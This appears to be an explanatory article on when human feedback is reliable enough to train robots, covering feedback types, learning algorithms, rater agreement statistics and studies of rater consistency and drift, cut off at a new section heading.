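# When human feedback is reliable enough to train robots in real-world settings

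## What human feedback to a robot is and what reliable means

In robot learning, human feedback is any signal a person gives about a robot's behaviour that the robot uses to learn, such as a rating, a choice between two attempts, a push on the arm or a press of the stop button. Engineers use it when they cannot specify good behaviour in advance, or when a robot with general skills has to adapt to a particular household or workplace. The people who give the feedback, called raters, make mistakes, change their minds and disagree with one another. Engineers therefore need to measure how far a robot can depend on raters, which requires a few definitions.

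Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, studied a very simple task, in which a robot had to reach for a green button and press it. The robot sensed where its gripper and the button were, and at each step it moved left, right, forward, backward or down by roughly four to five centimetres. The researchers cut recordings of its attempts into three-second clips, each showing one move, and hired 90 online workers to rate them. Half of the workers rated each clip "good" or "bad", and the other half rated it from zero to ten. The researchers then trained fresh copies of the robot's learning program, each on only one worker's ratings, and ran every copy ten times on the real arm.

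A robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it senses. A good policy for this task moves the robot to the button and then down. A reward is a number that expresses how good an action or its result was, and most learning programs adjust the policy to collect as much reward as they can. For the button task, the laboratory could write the reward itself: 0.4 to 0.5 points for a move towards the button, the same amount off for a move away, 10 points for pressing it, and one point off for going down in the wrong place. Yu and colleagues used this reward only to grade the copies, not to train them. A hundred different clips cannot cover the task's 3,500 combinations of situation and move. A robot that learns from people therefore usually also needs a reward model, a learned function that predicts how good people would judge behaviour to be, including behaviour that nobody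 has rated.

### Kinds of feedback

A click on "good" or "bad" is binary feedback, and a number on a scale is scalar feedback. In both cases the rater judges what the robot did, and the robot has to work out what it should have done instead. Scalar feedback carries more information because it can show degrees of praise, such as an 8 or a 10, but it is harder to use. Yu and colleagues point out that a person may not feel the step from 3 to 5 as equal to the step from 5 to 7. It is also unclear where blame stops and praise starts on a scale without negative numbers. Raters can score longer stretches of behaviour as well as single moves. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), a simulated arm learned to press a button from about three hundred human scores of its trajectories.

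A preference comparison requires less from the rater, who watches two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one without scoring either. The learner finds out which attempt was better, but not whether both were good or both were bad. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an exoskeleton, a powered frame that moves a person's limbs, which has to find a gait that is comfortable for its wearer. When two gaits are both bad, the wearer can hardly rank them.

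Other kinds of feedback supply or change the movement itself. In a demonstration, the person does the task, for instance by steering the robot with a joystick or guiding its arm by hand, and the robot records which action went with which situation. This works only if the person can do the task, and it teaches the robot little about situations the demonstrator never entered. A correction changes part of what the robot is doing. It can be a push, a spoken instruction or just a direction. In *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018), for example, the teacher indicates only whether the robot should have done more or less of something. Corrections take less effort than a full demonstration when the fault is small, but the person has to locate the fault correctly. In an intervention, a person takes over from the robot or stops it while it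 acts, perhaps without intending to teach it anything.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) explains how a robot can still learn from an intervention. It treats every kind of feedback as a choice among options, some of them unstated. In its example, a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it. If the person compares a path over the rug with a path around it and picks the path around, the robot can discard every reward function under which going on the rug is good. It learns nothing about the goal, because both paths end there. A demonstration of the path around the rug rules out more reward functions, because the person implicitly chose that path over all others, including those that never reach the goal. If the person pushes the robot, it finds the path closest to its original plan that passes through the point where the person moved it, and takes that path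 to be better than the ones other pushes would have produced. If the person switches the robot off, it can infer that they preferred "what it had done so far, and then standing still" to "what it was about to do".

By the same logic, leaving the switch alone counts as choosing to let the robot continue, but only if the person was watching.

### Three ways to read a rating

Even simple feedback such as "good" is ambiguous. Researchers have built learning algorithms on three different interpretations of it, and the interpretation they choose determines what counts as a rater's mistake.

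Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, treat the rating as a reward for what the robot has just done. Their framework, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), fits a model that predicts the rating each action would get in each situation, and the robot takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning (trial-and-error learning from reward), TAMER does not add up future ratings, because Knox and Stone assume that an attentive person has already weighed the long-term consequences before giving a rating. When the person gives no rating, the model stays the same, since the person may have stopped paying attention.

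MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, read it as a judgement relative to the robot's current behaviour. "Good" then means roughly "better than what you usually do here". Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), equates the rating with a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is what it can expect if it behaves as usual from s onwards. The advantage of the action is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose three possible moves are worth 2, 5 and 8 points. If the robot nearly always makes the 2-point move, the 5-point move has an advantage of about +3 and earns praise. Once the robot nearly always makes the 8-point move, the advantage of the 5-point move drops to about −3 and it earns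 blame. In an experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, participants training a virtual dog judged the same step differently depending on how the dog had behaved before, which suggests that people do give feedback this way.

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), read the rating as a label on the action: this was the right thing to do, or it was not. They write C for the probability that a label matches the best policy. One minus C is then the flip rate, the probability that a rater's binary judgement is the opposite of the one the rater's own standard implies. If an action has collected Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a right action is

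C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C at 0.8, a surplus of two "right" labels raises that probability to 94 per cent. With C at 0.55, barely better than chance, the robot needs a surplus of about fourteen to reach the same probability. Griffith and colleagues tested their method in two small video games with a simulated teacher, a program that generates the feedback, so their results show how the arithmetic works but not how people behave. The formula also depends on errors being independent. If a rater misjudges an action the same way every time, more labels make the robot more certain of the wrong answer.

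Suppose a rater calls a move good in the morning and bad in the afternoon. If the ratings are meant to label the right action, one of them is wrong. If they judge the move relative to the robot's current behaviour, both may be right, because the robot had improved by the afternoon. A count of contradictions may therefore include ratings that were not errors.

However a rating is interpreted, the robot has to match it to the right action. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay in human feedback at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot, a small wheeled base with a camera, chose a new action every 33 milliseconds, so a rating came about 6 to 24 actions late. To compensate, COACH applies each rating to the action a fixed number of steps back and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before it. TAMER spreads the credit over the recent actions.

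### The standard model of a comparison

For preference comparisons most researchers use one formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(R(A) − R(B))))

P is the probability that the rater picks A. A and B are the two pieces of behaviour, R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards they deserve by the rater's own standard, and exp is the exponential function. The rationality coefficient b, which is zero or greater, measures how sharply the rater's choices follow differences in reward. Statisticians call the version with b fixed at 1 the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey mainly about language models, presents it in that form. Jeon and colleagues include the coefficient, written as β, and extend the formula from two options to any number, so it also covers demonstrations, corrections and the off switch.

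If attempt A deserves 12 points and attempt B deserves 11, a rater with b = 0.5 picks A with probability 0.62, since the exponent is −0.5. At b = 3 the probability is 0.95. At b = 0 the rater is equally likely to pick either attempt, and as b grows without limit, the probability of picking the better one approaches 1.

The same two numbers show how much a robot should learn from one answer. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that A is better by one point or that B is better by one point, and the rater picks A. The robot should now be 62 per cent sure that A is better if b is 0.5, and 95 per cent sure if b is 3. A robot that assumes b is 3 when its rater's b is actually 0.5 will treat every answer as near proof when it is only a weak hint.

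Under this model, errors are concentrated in close comparisons. At b = 3, a rater picks the better attempt only 65 per cent of the time when the difference is 0.2 points, and almost always when it is four points. A rater with a constant flip rate errs equally often on obvious and close comparisons. This model better describes a careful rater facing hard comparisons, while a constant flip rate better describes someone who clicks while looking elsewhere.

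To fit a reward model, the learner searches for the function R that makes people's actual choices most probable under the formula. As Liu and colleagues explain, comparisons can determine only differences in reward. Adding a hundred points to every attempt leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Comparisons also can't determine the scale of the rewards, because b and the difference appear only as a product, so halving b while doubling every reward changes nothing. An estimate of a rater's rationality is therefore meaningful only once the researcher has fixed that scale.

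### Agreement and validity

"Reliable" feedback can mean several things. Self-agreement is how often one rater gives the same judgement on seeing the same behaviour again. Yu and colleagues measured it by showing workers 100 clips and then, without telling them, the same 100 again. Those who clicked "good" or "bad" gave the same judgement 76.3 per cent of the time on average. Inter-rater agreement is how often different raters give the same judgement on the same behaviour. Researchers can compute both measures without knowing which judgements are correct, which makes them easy to report. Validity is whether the feedback reflects what the owner or designer wants the robot to achieve.

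Raters can agree perfectly even when their feedback has no validity. If the camera in the button task stood straight in front of the robot, a gripper ten centimetres short of the button could appear to be on top of it. Every worker would click "good", and would do so again when shown the same clip later. Self-agreement and inter-rater agreement would both be perfect, but the robot would learn to stop short of the button. This is a systematic error, one that recurs in the same direction for the same behaviour, so adding more workers would not average it out. A second camera or a sensor in the button would expose it.

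People can also disagree when each of them gives valid feedback. Two people who live with a household robot may want the cups in different cupboards. Their judgements conflict on every clip, but each is a valid source on what he or she wants.

Low self-agreement limits validity, provided the rater's standard is meant to stay fixed. Suppose a rater watches 100 clips twice and changes the verdict on 20 of them. One of the two verdicts on each of those 20 clips must be wrong, so at least 20 of the 200 judgements are wrong and the rater can be right at most 90 per cent of the time. High self-agreement, however, does not guarantee high validity.

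In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues distinguish disagreement between raters and the researchers who hired them from disagreement among raters or within one rater's own judgements. The first kind comes close to a lack of validity, if the researchers know what they want. An example they cite from language tasks suggests they may not. Hired workers agreed with the researchers on 38 per cent of judgements in a sentiment task and 46 per cent in a summarisation task, but on a small subset of the tasks the researchers agreed with one another only 60 per cent of the time.

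### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw percentages of agreement flatter raters who give nearly everything the same mark. If two people each call 90 per cent of clips good, they will agree on most clips even if neither has looked at the screen. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, now known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here, p_o is the observed share of clips on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each mark. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree on every clip, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

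Suppose two raters agree on 84 of 100 clips. If each calls 90 per cent of the clips good, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.02 / 0.18, or 0.11. If each calls half of the clips good, chance agreement is 0.5, and kappa is 0.34 / 0.5, or 0.68. The raw agreement is the same in both cases, but in the first it gives almost no evidence that the raters were responding to the robot. If both raters call every clip good, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. The same calculation works for self-agreement, using two sessions from one person instead of two raters.

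Cohen's kappa handles two raters, and in its plain form it counts a 7 against an 8 as just as much of a disagreement as a 0 against a 10. For scalar feedback that is far too harsh. Krippendorff's alpha, which Klaus Krippendorff developed for the analysis of texts, avoids both limits. It is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement the researcher observes and D_e the disagreement that chance would produce. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two marks. With squared differences, a 7 against an 8 counts as 1 and a 2 against a 9 counts as 49. Alpha also takes any number of raters and copes with missing ratings, which matters when each person has seen only some of the clips.

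Neither coefficient measures validity. The workers with the badly placed camera could reach a kappa of 1 if the film also contained some moves they could all see were bad.

### What real settings add

The button study was close to a best case for feedback because it used one short task, showed everyone the same clips, and had a reward that the laboratory could write down. Its workers were ordinary online workers, but they only had to watch and click.

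Baraka and colleagues assume that a robot's teacher has some expertise in the task, but not necessarily any in robotics, machine learning or teaching. The people who give a robot feedback at work fit this description, and they may not know what the robot can sense. In a laboratory, researchers can catch misunderstandings in person or answer questions over chat, but in a warehouse or a kitchen there is often nobody to do this.

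Baraka and colleagues warn that a robot may get conflicting feedback for similar actions depending on how closely the person was watching. It is unclear how much harm this does. Kaufmann and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether distraction lowers the quality of answers in online surveys, and when they wrote, they knew of no study that had measured its effect on this kind of feedback. They cited survey research in which people answered quite differently late in a long session, but could cite no measurement of fatigue's effect in robot or agent training.

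The behaviour that people judge also keeps changing. The robot does new things as it learns, and its surroundings change, so this month's raters judge kinds of attempts that last month's raters never saw. Testing whether raters agree with themselves requires showing them exactly the same behaviour twice, which doesn't happen on its own. Someone has to record the behaviour and play it back, but a person watching a recording is no longer in the situation in which the robot will ask for feedback.

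Human feedback is also harder to check outside the laboratory. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a household robot that arrives in a new home with general training and has to learn where its owners want things and which habits annoy them. They note that a true reward function may not exist when only subjective and possibly inconsistent preferences can decide what is good. Yu and colleagues could compare every rating with the laboratory's own reward. The household robot's owners can check some results, such as whether the cup ended up in the right cupboard, but they can check the rest only against more human judgement. Simulated teachers do not solve this problem because, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, they need a known reward, which practical applications generally lack.

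## How consistent people are with themselves and with each other

The study by Yu and colleagues shows how consistent people are when they judge button pressing, which is about as easy a task as a rater could be given. The researchers recruited 90 raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They wanted ordinary workers, so they did not require the site's "Masters" qualification and only screened out likely bots, by requiring at least 50 approved jobs and an approval rate of 95 per cent. Each worker first read a short instruction and watched a film of a person pressing the button. The film showed a person because a film of the robot arm might have suggested how well a robot should do.

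The hundred clips came from six attempts by a partly trained robot, three of which succeeded, and the workers saw them in order. Three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand did not notice that the second hundred clips repeated the first.

The robot behaved identically in both halves because the clips were recordings, so raters could not have changed their judgments in response to any improvement. At most, some raters may have needed the first half to learn how the robot usually moved.

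The binary raters agreed with themselves 76.3 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a flip rate of about 14 per cent if their errors were independent. The scalar raters repeated their exact mark on only 25.2 per cent of clips, came within one point on 58.2 per cent, and came within two points on 77.7 per cent. Binary feedback was significantly more consistent than scalar feedback when the scalar marks had to match exactly or within one point, but the difference disappeared when they could differ by two.

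Yu and colleagues conclude that scalar feedback is about as consistent as binary feedback if mismatches of up to two points are allowed. But a two-point mismatch can matter if a robot treats scores above five as praise. If a rater gives a move 4 and later 6, the scores count as consistent, but the robot would treat the first as blame and the second as praise. If a rater gives 10 and later 7, the scores count as inconsistent, although the robot would treat both as praise.

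### What chance alone would produce

A wide tolerance also makes chance agreement more likely, and Yu and colleagues report their percentages without correcting for this. A worker who chose at random, with every option equally likely, would repeat the first verdict half the time with two buttons. With eleven marks, there are 121 equally likely pairs of first and second mark. The two marks are identical in 11 pairs, one point apart in 20 and two points apart in 18. Chance agreement is therefore 9 per cent for exact matches (11/121), 26 per cent within one point (31/121) and 40 per cent within two (49/121).

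Real ratings are less evenly spread. In the button study, most raters used the scale in a balanced way, but some gave mostly high marks. The table below therefore includes a second, invented case with bunched marks, in which binary raters call 70 per cent of clips good and scalar raters use only the marks from 5 to 10, each equally often.

| Feedback | Observed agreement | Chance, even marks | Kappa, even marks | Chance, bunched marks | Kappa, bunched marks |
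|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.3% | 50% | 0.53 | 58% | 0.44 |
| Scalar, exact match | 25.2% | 9% | 0.18 | 17% | 0.10 |
| Scalar, within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% | 0.44 | 44% | 0.25 |
| Scalar, within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% | 0.63 | 67% | 0.33 |

Scalar feedback with a two-point tolerance is more consistent than binary feedback if raters spread their marks evenly, but less consistent if they bunch them. The published averages therefore don't show which kind of feedback people give more consistently. Finding out would require computing kappa for each rater from that rater's own marks. The table does show that exact scalar marks are a poor signal however raters spread their marks, so a robot that treats the difference between a 6 and a 7 as meaningful is mostly learning from noise.

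### Drift within one rater

Some of the inconsistency was an overall shift towards higher or lower ratings. Yu and colleagues compared each worker's average rating in the first and second sessions and counted a shift if the two differed by more than 0.5 points on the ten-point scale, or by more than 0.05 for binary feedback (a net change of more than five clips in a hundred). By this measure, 74 of the 90 workers shifted, with 48 becoming more generous and 26 becoming harsher.

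Binary raters can cross the threshold for a shift fairly often by chance. A binary rater changed about 24 verdicts in a hundred. If each change was equally likely to go either way, the net change would still exceed five clips about a quarter of the time, so random changes alone would make 11 or 12 of the 45 binary raters appear to shift. In fact, 33 did. Among scalar raters, 41 of 45 shifted, and random changes seldom move the average of a hundred marks by half a point. Most of the drift is therefore probably real, though the total of 74 raters overstates it somewhat.

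A stricter statistical test found a significant change between sessions for 15 of the 45 binary raters and 27 of the 45 scalar raters. Scalar feedback may drift more, or a finer scale may make the same drift easier to detect.

Yu and colleagues suggest that workers became more generous because the task was simple and they expected the robot to do well at it. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, borrow another explanation, called response shift, from research on medical patients, who adjust their internal standards over time and then describe the same condition differently. In the button study, this would mean that a rater marks the first clumsy move without knowing how much clumsier the robot can get, and has seen the whole range by the second session.

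Drift in a rater's standards harms a robot's training more than random error does, because it shifts many ratings in the same direction. If a rater's scores rise by a point over an afternoon, a robot training at the same time gets more reward for later behaviour than for equally good earlier behaviour. Collecting more ratings that afternoon does not cancel this out. Having the rater score a few earlier clips again would reveal the drift.

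### Comparing one rater with another

Yu and colleagues also compared every worker with each of the 44 others who gave the same kind of feedback. On average, a binary rater's pattern of ratings differed significantly from those of 58.1 per cent of the others, and a scalar rater's from those of 84.4 per cent. The test behind these figures does not measure disagreement about the robot.

The Wilcoxon rank-sum test pools two people's ratings, ranks them from lowest to highest, and adds up the ranks of one person's ratings. If both people's ratings came from the same distribution, that sum should be close to its expected value, and a sum far from it counts as a significant difference. The test does not account for which clip each rating belongs to. If one rater calls clips 1 to 50 good and clips 51 to 100 bad, and another does the opposite, they disagree on every clip, but the test shows no difference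 because each gave 50 good ratings and 50 bad ones. If one rater always scores clips two points lower than the other, they rank the clips in the same order, but the test shows a clear difference.

For binary feedback, the test can detect only that two people called different shares of the clips good, so the 58.1 per cent shows how widely workers differ in leniency. The 84.4 per cent for scalar feedback reflects both leniency and other habits in using the scale, and more levels give the test more differences to detect. Neither figure measures how often two workers would disagree about whether a particular move helped.

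Studies of robots that move among people have measured, clip by clip, how well raters agree with themselves and with each other. In *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation*, Bachiller, Rodriguez-Criado and colleagues (2021) showed raters four-second clips of a simulated robot in a room with people. Raters gave the robot's behaviour in the last second two scores from 0 to 100, one for not disturbing the people and one for moving efficiently towards the goal without disturbing them. They could replay a clip as often as they liked. The scale had labels, such as "undesirable" at 20 and "good" at 60, and written guidelines settled some cases in advance, such as a zero for hitting a wall.

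Four of the raters each marked 200 duplicate clips. Bachiller and colleagues measured agreement with a linearly weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement in proportion to the distance between the two marks. On disturbance, the raters' self-agreement ranged from 0.81 to 0.88, and their agreement with one another from 0.56 to 0.85. On the second question, self-agreement ranged from 0.71 to 0.76 and inter-rater agreement from 0.57 to 0.74. They attribute the lower figures on the second question to the question itself, since people can differ widely on what counts as an efficient route to the goal.

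Measuring how well the same raters agree with themselves and with each other makes it possible to tell a personal standard from carelessness. On disturbance, one rater's self-agreement was 0.81, but that rater's agreement with the other three was only 0.56 to 0.63, while those three agreed with each other at 0.75 to 0.85. The first rater evidently applied a consistent standard that the others did not share, and rating more clips would not have resolved the difference. On the efficiency question, a different rater agreed with a colleague at 0.74 and with their own earlier ratings of repeated clips at only 0.71, so nothing suggests that those two applied different standards. Their disagreements look like ordinary inconsistency, which averaging can reduce.

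These raters appear to have been more consistent than the workers in the button study, even after correction for chance. The labelled scale, the guidelines and the replays may all have helped. Practice may have helped too, since six people produced more than 13,000 scores in total.

A newer study from an overlapping group of researchers, *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues, 2025), went less smoothly. Its 49 participants rated videos of whole robot journeys, most of them simulated, on a slider from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". Each video came with a description of the robot's job, because speeding past bystanders may be acceptable for a robot carrying urgent medical equipment but not for one returning to its charger. Every survey included 15 control questions, and participants saw five of them twice.

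The researchers dropped 15 people who had not answered all the control questions. They measured the consistency of the other 34 with a kappa that penalises the square of the distance between scores. The thresholds were low, at 0.1 for agreement with oneself and 0.2 for agreement with the average of the more consistent raters. Eight people still fell below the first threshold, and the researchers removed six more who fell below the second. They kept 4,402 of the original 6,481 scores.

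Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues acknowledge that five repeated questions are too few to judge one person reliably. A single slip can change a rater's kappa a great deal, so they set the thresholds low. Even so, they excluded more than a third of the people who finished the controls, judging their ratings too erratic or too unusual to use. Removing someone who contradicts himself reduces noise, but removing someone who deviates from the average may exclude a consistent person with a minority view, like the one in the earlier study. A robot that will drive among all kinds of people needs to learn what makes that person comfortable too.

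Trained judges with a detailed rubric agree much more closely. In *Eval-Actions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), ten experts scored films of real robot arms doing household and tabletop tasks, such as stacking bowls or tidying a medicine box. They rated each attempt's overall quality in whole numbers from 1 to 10, based on whether the robot finished the task, how smoothly it moved, whether it bumped into or dropped things, and how long it took. On average, an expert's scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with those of the others, where 1 means an identical order.

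The intraclass correlation for a single expert was 0.88. This coefficient is roughly the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the attempts rather than differences between the judges. Averaging the scores of all ten experts raised it to 0.99. Agreement was easier because the experts knew whether each attempt had succeeded before they scored it, and because the collection deliberately mixed outright failures with clumsy and smooth successes. Judges can agree well across a range that wide and still disagree about which of two decent attempts is better, and training a robot in its late stages requires feedback that can make that distinction.

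When the question has a visible answer, people may not disagree at all. *EndoRSI* (2026) describes a robot that learned to steer an endoscope, a tube with a camera for looking inside the body, in models on a laboratory bench and in tissue outside the body. An outside evaluator who watched the videos agreed with the outcome recorded live on all 546 trials, for a kappa of 1.00. Three raters also timed the successful trials, and their times agreed almost perfectly, with intraclass correlations of 0.994 in one series and 0.956 in another. One attentive observer can therefore be enough to judge whether a robot reached its target, but judgments of how well it did depend on each observer's idea of quality.

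### Different credit for the same failure

Raters can also agree on what success is and still grade failures by different rules. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, tested this with the card game Set. Each card has a number, a shape, a colour and a fill, and each of these features comes in three versions. A player looks for a set, which is three cards that are either all the same or all different on every feature. Each board had 12 cards, and exactly one of the 220 possible choices of three cards was a set.

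Thirty-six participants watched in person as a wheeled robot with an arm and animated eyes pointed at three cards at a time until it found the set. They rated each choice from 1 to 10. A screen in front of them highlighted the correct answer, and they believed their ratings would help the robot learn later. But the robot followed a script, so everyone saw it make the same 34 choices, 26 of them wrong, although most of the boards came in random order.

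The script varied how many solution cards the robot's choice contained, up to two, and on how many of the four features it satisfied the rules, up to three. A choice could score high on one measure and low on the other. The robot might pick two correct cards and a third that broke the rules on every feature, or three wrong cards that obeyed the rules on everything except colour. For each participant, Georgiou and colleagues fitted a formula that predicted the mark from these two measures. On average, the formulas explained 84 per cent of the variation in a participant's marks, so most people were following something close to a rule.

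Participants followed different rules when giving marks. Seven gave significant weight only to the features, nine only to the solution cards, and 20 to both. They agreed about successes, which averaged 9.87, but their marks for failures varied widely around an average of 4.20. How hard a participant had found the same board made no difference to the marks.

To test how these habits affect a learner, the researchers used each participant's formula to mark choices on 10 million simulated boards, reduced to eight cards each. They trained a separate neural network on each set of marks, then tested every network on finding the set on 1,000 new boards. The networks' average accuracy was 62.9 per cent, ranging from 3.2 per cent for the worst to 100 per cent for the best. Guessing would find 1.8 per cent of the sets, since an eight-card board has 56 possible choices.

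The simulated marks contained no random error, because a formula always gives the same mark to the same choice, so all the difference between 3.2 and 100 per cent came from what the formulas rewarded. A formula gives its top mark only to the correct set, as long as it gives positive weight to at least one way of being nearly right and doesn't penalise the other. Even the poor networks may therefore have been trained on marks that were highest for the right answer. They probably did badly because the pattern in their marks was harder to learn from the cards. A network can work out the number of correct features from the three chosen cards alone, but it has to solve the whole board to know how many of those cards belong to the solution.

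Participants who knew more about machine learning, artificial intelligence or Set did not produce significantly better networks. With 36 people, the study could have missed a moderate effect, but it does not support choosing teachers by expertise. High self-agreement does not identify a good teacher either, since all of these simulated teachers had perfect self-agreement. The size of the effect was measured only for this game and this type of network, and Georgiou and colleagues do not claim that it carries over to other tasks. But many robot tasks offer a similar choice. A person may reward a gripper for getting close to a cup, or for approaching it at the right angle.

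### Reading each rater on his or her own scale

If raters differ mainly in how they use the numbers, a program can try to learn each person's habits before it passes the feedback to the robot. Yu and colleagues had some reason to think that scalar feedback was worth correcting in this way. They compared binary and scalar feedback with the values that three learning algorithms assume a rating stands for: the advantage of a move in COACH, its long-term value in TAMER and its rank among the possible moves in Policy Shaping. They found no significant difference between the two kinds of feedback on any of the three. This does not prove that the two are equally valid, but the greater variation in scalar marks had not visibly weakened their link to the quality of the moves. Scalar feedback also took little extra time to collect, an average of 29 minutes and 56 seconds per worker, compared with 29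 minutes and 22 seconds for binary feedback.

The researchers' filter, STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics), turns each mark into praise or blame and gives it a weight. It needs no examples of correctly labelled marks. For the first 20 marks, it puts those above the average into a praise pile and the rest into a blame pile. It then tries each new mark in both piles and keeps it in the one that leaves the piles further apart. The distance between the piles, called the Wasserstein distance, is how far the marks in one pile would have to move, on average, to match the other. When the piles do not overlap, this is the difference between their averages.

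A harsh rater might have marks of 5, 5, 6 and 6 in the praise pile, averaging 5.5, and 1, 1, 2 and 2 in the blame pile, averaging 1.5. If the rater then gives a 4, adding it to the praise pile lowers that average to 5.2 and leaves the two averages 3.7 apart. Adding it to the blame pile raises that average to 2.0 and leaves them 3.5 apart. The filter files the 4 as praise because that keeps the averages further apart. A program that counted only marks above 5 as praise would have treated the 4 and both 5s as blame.

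The filter then gives each mark a weight. A mark on the far side of its pile's centre, away from the other pile, is strong praise or strong blame and gets a weight above 1, while a mark on the near side gets less than 1. For two well-separated, bell-shaped piles, the weights run from about 1.5 to 2 on the far side and from about 0.5 to 1 on the near side. On the near side, the published formula gives the lowest weight to marks close to their own pile's centre and raises it back towards 1 as marks approach the other pile, whereas one would expect a measure of confidence to fall.

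The filter is also designed to keep the two piles from overlapping. If a new mark lies within three standard deviations of the centre of both piles, the filter moves the lowest praise mark to the blame pile and the highest blame mark to the praise pile, unless the new mark is itself one of these extremes. The robot then learns from the weight multiplied by +1 for praise or −1 for blame.

To test the filter, Yu and colleagues trained one new TAMER robot on each binary rater's feedback and four on each scalar rater's marks, 225 robots in all. Of the four, one used STEADY and one used the raw mark minus five. The third treated marks above five as praise and the rest as blame, and the fourth compared each mark with the average of the latest 20. The researchers then ran each trained robot ten times on the real arm and scored the runs using the laboratory's own reward, which ranged from −50 points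 for the worst possible run to 14 for a perfect one. Robots trained with STEADY averaged 4.22 points more than those trained on binary feedback. They also averaged 5.12 points more than robots trained on raw marks, 4.99 more than those trained with the fixed cutoff at five, and 6.07 more than those trained with the moving average.

Because of these differences, the three simple treatments of scalar marks all did slightly worse on average than plain "good" and "bad" clicks. The ten-point scale helped only after a program had adapted to the person using it. The fixed cutoff fails for harsh and generous raters. The moving average treats the below-average marks in any stretch as blame, even when the robot did everything right. The gain of 4.22 points is worth having, but it is less than half of the 10 points for pressing the button, and it comes from comparing two different groups of 45 people.

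STEADY was also not designed to handle slow drift in a rater's marks. Its piles keep old marks indefinitely, so if a rater becomes more generous over several weeks, the early marks will keep the dividing line too low and the filter will classify mild criticism as praise. The button study could not detect this because each worker rated about ten minutes of film in a single sitting, and Yu and colleagues say that they did not address longer-term changes. The workers also never saw a robot respond to their marks, whereas someone who gives a 3 and sees no change in the robot's behavior might give the next mistake a 0.

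Kharyal and colleagues let raters choose how many rating classes to use. Eight people, seven of whom worked or studied in computing, rated clips of a simulated arm that had to reach a red target and stay there, a simulated one-legged hopper that had to move forward without falling, or both. Raters who had already given the lowest mark and then saw something worse could add a class below it, and they could skip clips that were hard to judge. Their scales had 4 to 12 classes, averaging 6.2 for the arm and 6.6 for the hopper. Some raters put only one clip in one of their classes.

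A 4 can be the top mark from one rater and a middling one from another. Kharyal and colleagues published the ratings without putting them on a common scale, and they warn against comparing the raw numbers across people. Their learning method, R4 (Ranked Return Regression for Reinforcement Learning), avoids the problem because it trains a separate reward model for each rater and uses only the order of that person's classes, not how far apart the rater considered them. The program draws one clip from each class, has the reward model predict a total reward for each clip, and ranks the predictions. It then adjusts the model to reduce the average squared difference between rank and class. If three clips belong to classes 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the error is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 0.67.

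Under this design, the program always draws the same clip from a class that contains only one. A single mistaken mark can therefore have as much influence as an entire class of thirty clips.

With 100 ratings per person, simulated robots trained with R4 did significantly better than robots trained with an older method that ties each class to a fixed band of reward. By the simulator's own reward, the arm averaged −28 points with R4 and −45 with the older method, and the hopper averaged 1,410 and 724 respectively. In the arm task, ratings that a program generated from the true reward worked only slightly better than the human ones. In another simulated task, the researchers moved some of the program's ratings up or down by one class. R4 with 80 per cent of its ratings altered did about as well as the older method with 10 per cent altered. When errors are random, R4 in effect learns the average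 rating a clip would get if it were rated many times, so it can recover the right order as long as better clips get higher ratings on average.

Raters often gave different scores to clips with nearly the same simulator reward. Kharyal and colleagues infer that people value things the simulator's reward leaves out, which fits with the fact that they had told raters to prefer slow, controlled arm movements. But inconsistent raters would have produced the same pattern. Asking raters to score some clips twice would distinguish the two explanations.

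STEADY and R4 both help when people give different numbers for the same judgement. Neither would resolve the disagreement in the card game, where participants who counted solution cards ranked some of the robot's failures in the opposite order from those who counted features.

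## How the robot, the task and the interface change the feedback

STEADY and R4 infer a rater's habits from that rater's own ratings, which works only as long as the habits stay the same. But one person may praise a movement by a clumsy robot and punish the same movement by a skilled one, or miss a fault that a different camera would have shown. The level of agreement measured with certain people in a certain set-up can therefore change with a new robot, camera or question. Most experiments on these influences measured the feedback but did not train a robot on it.

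### The robot's current skill

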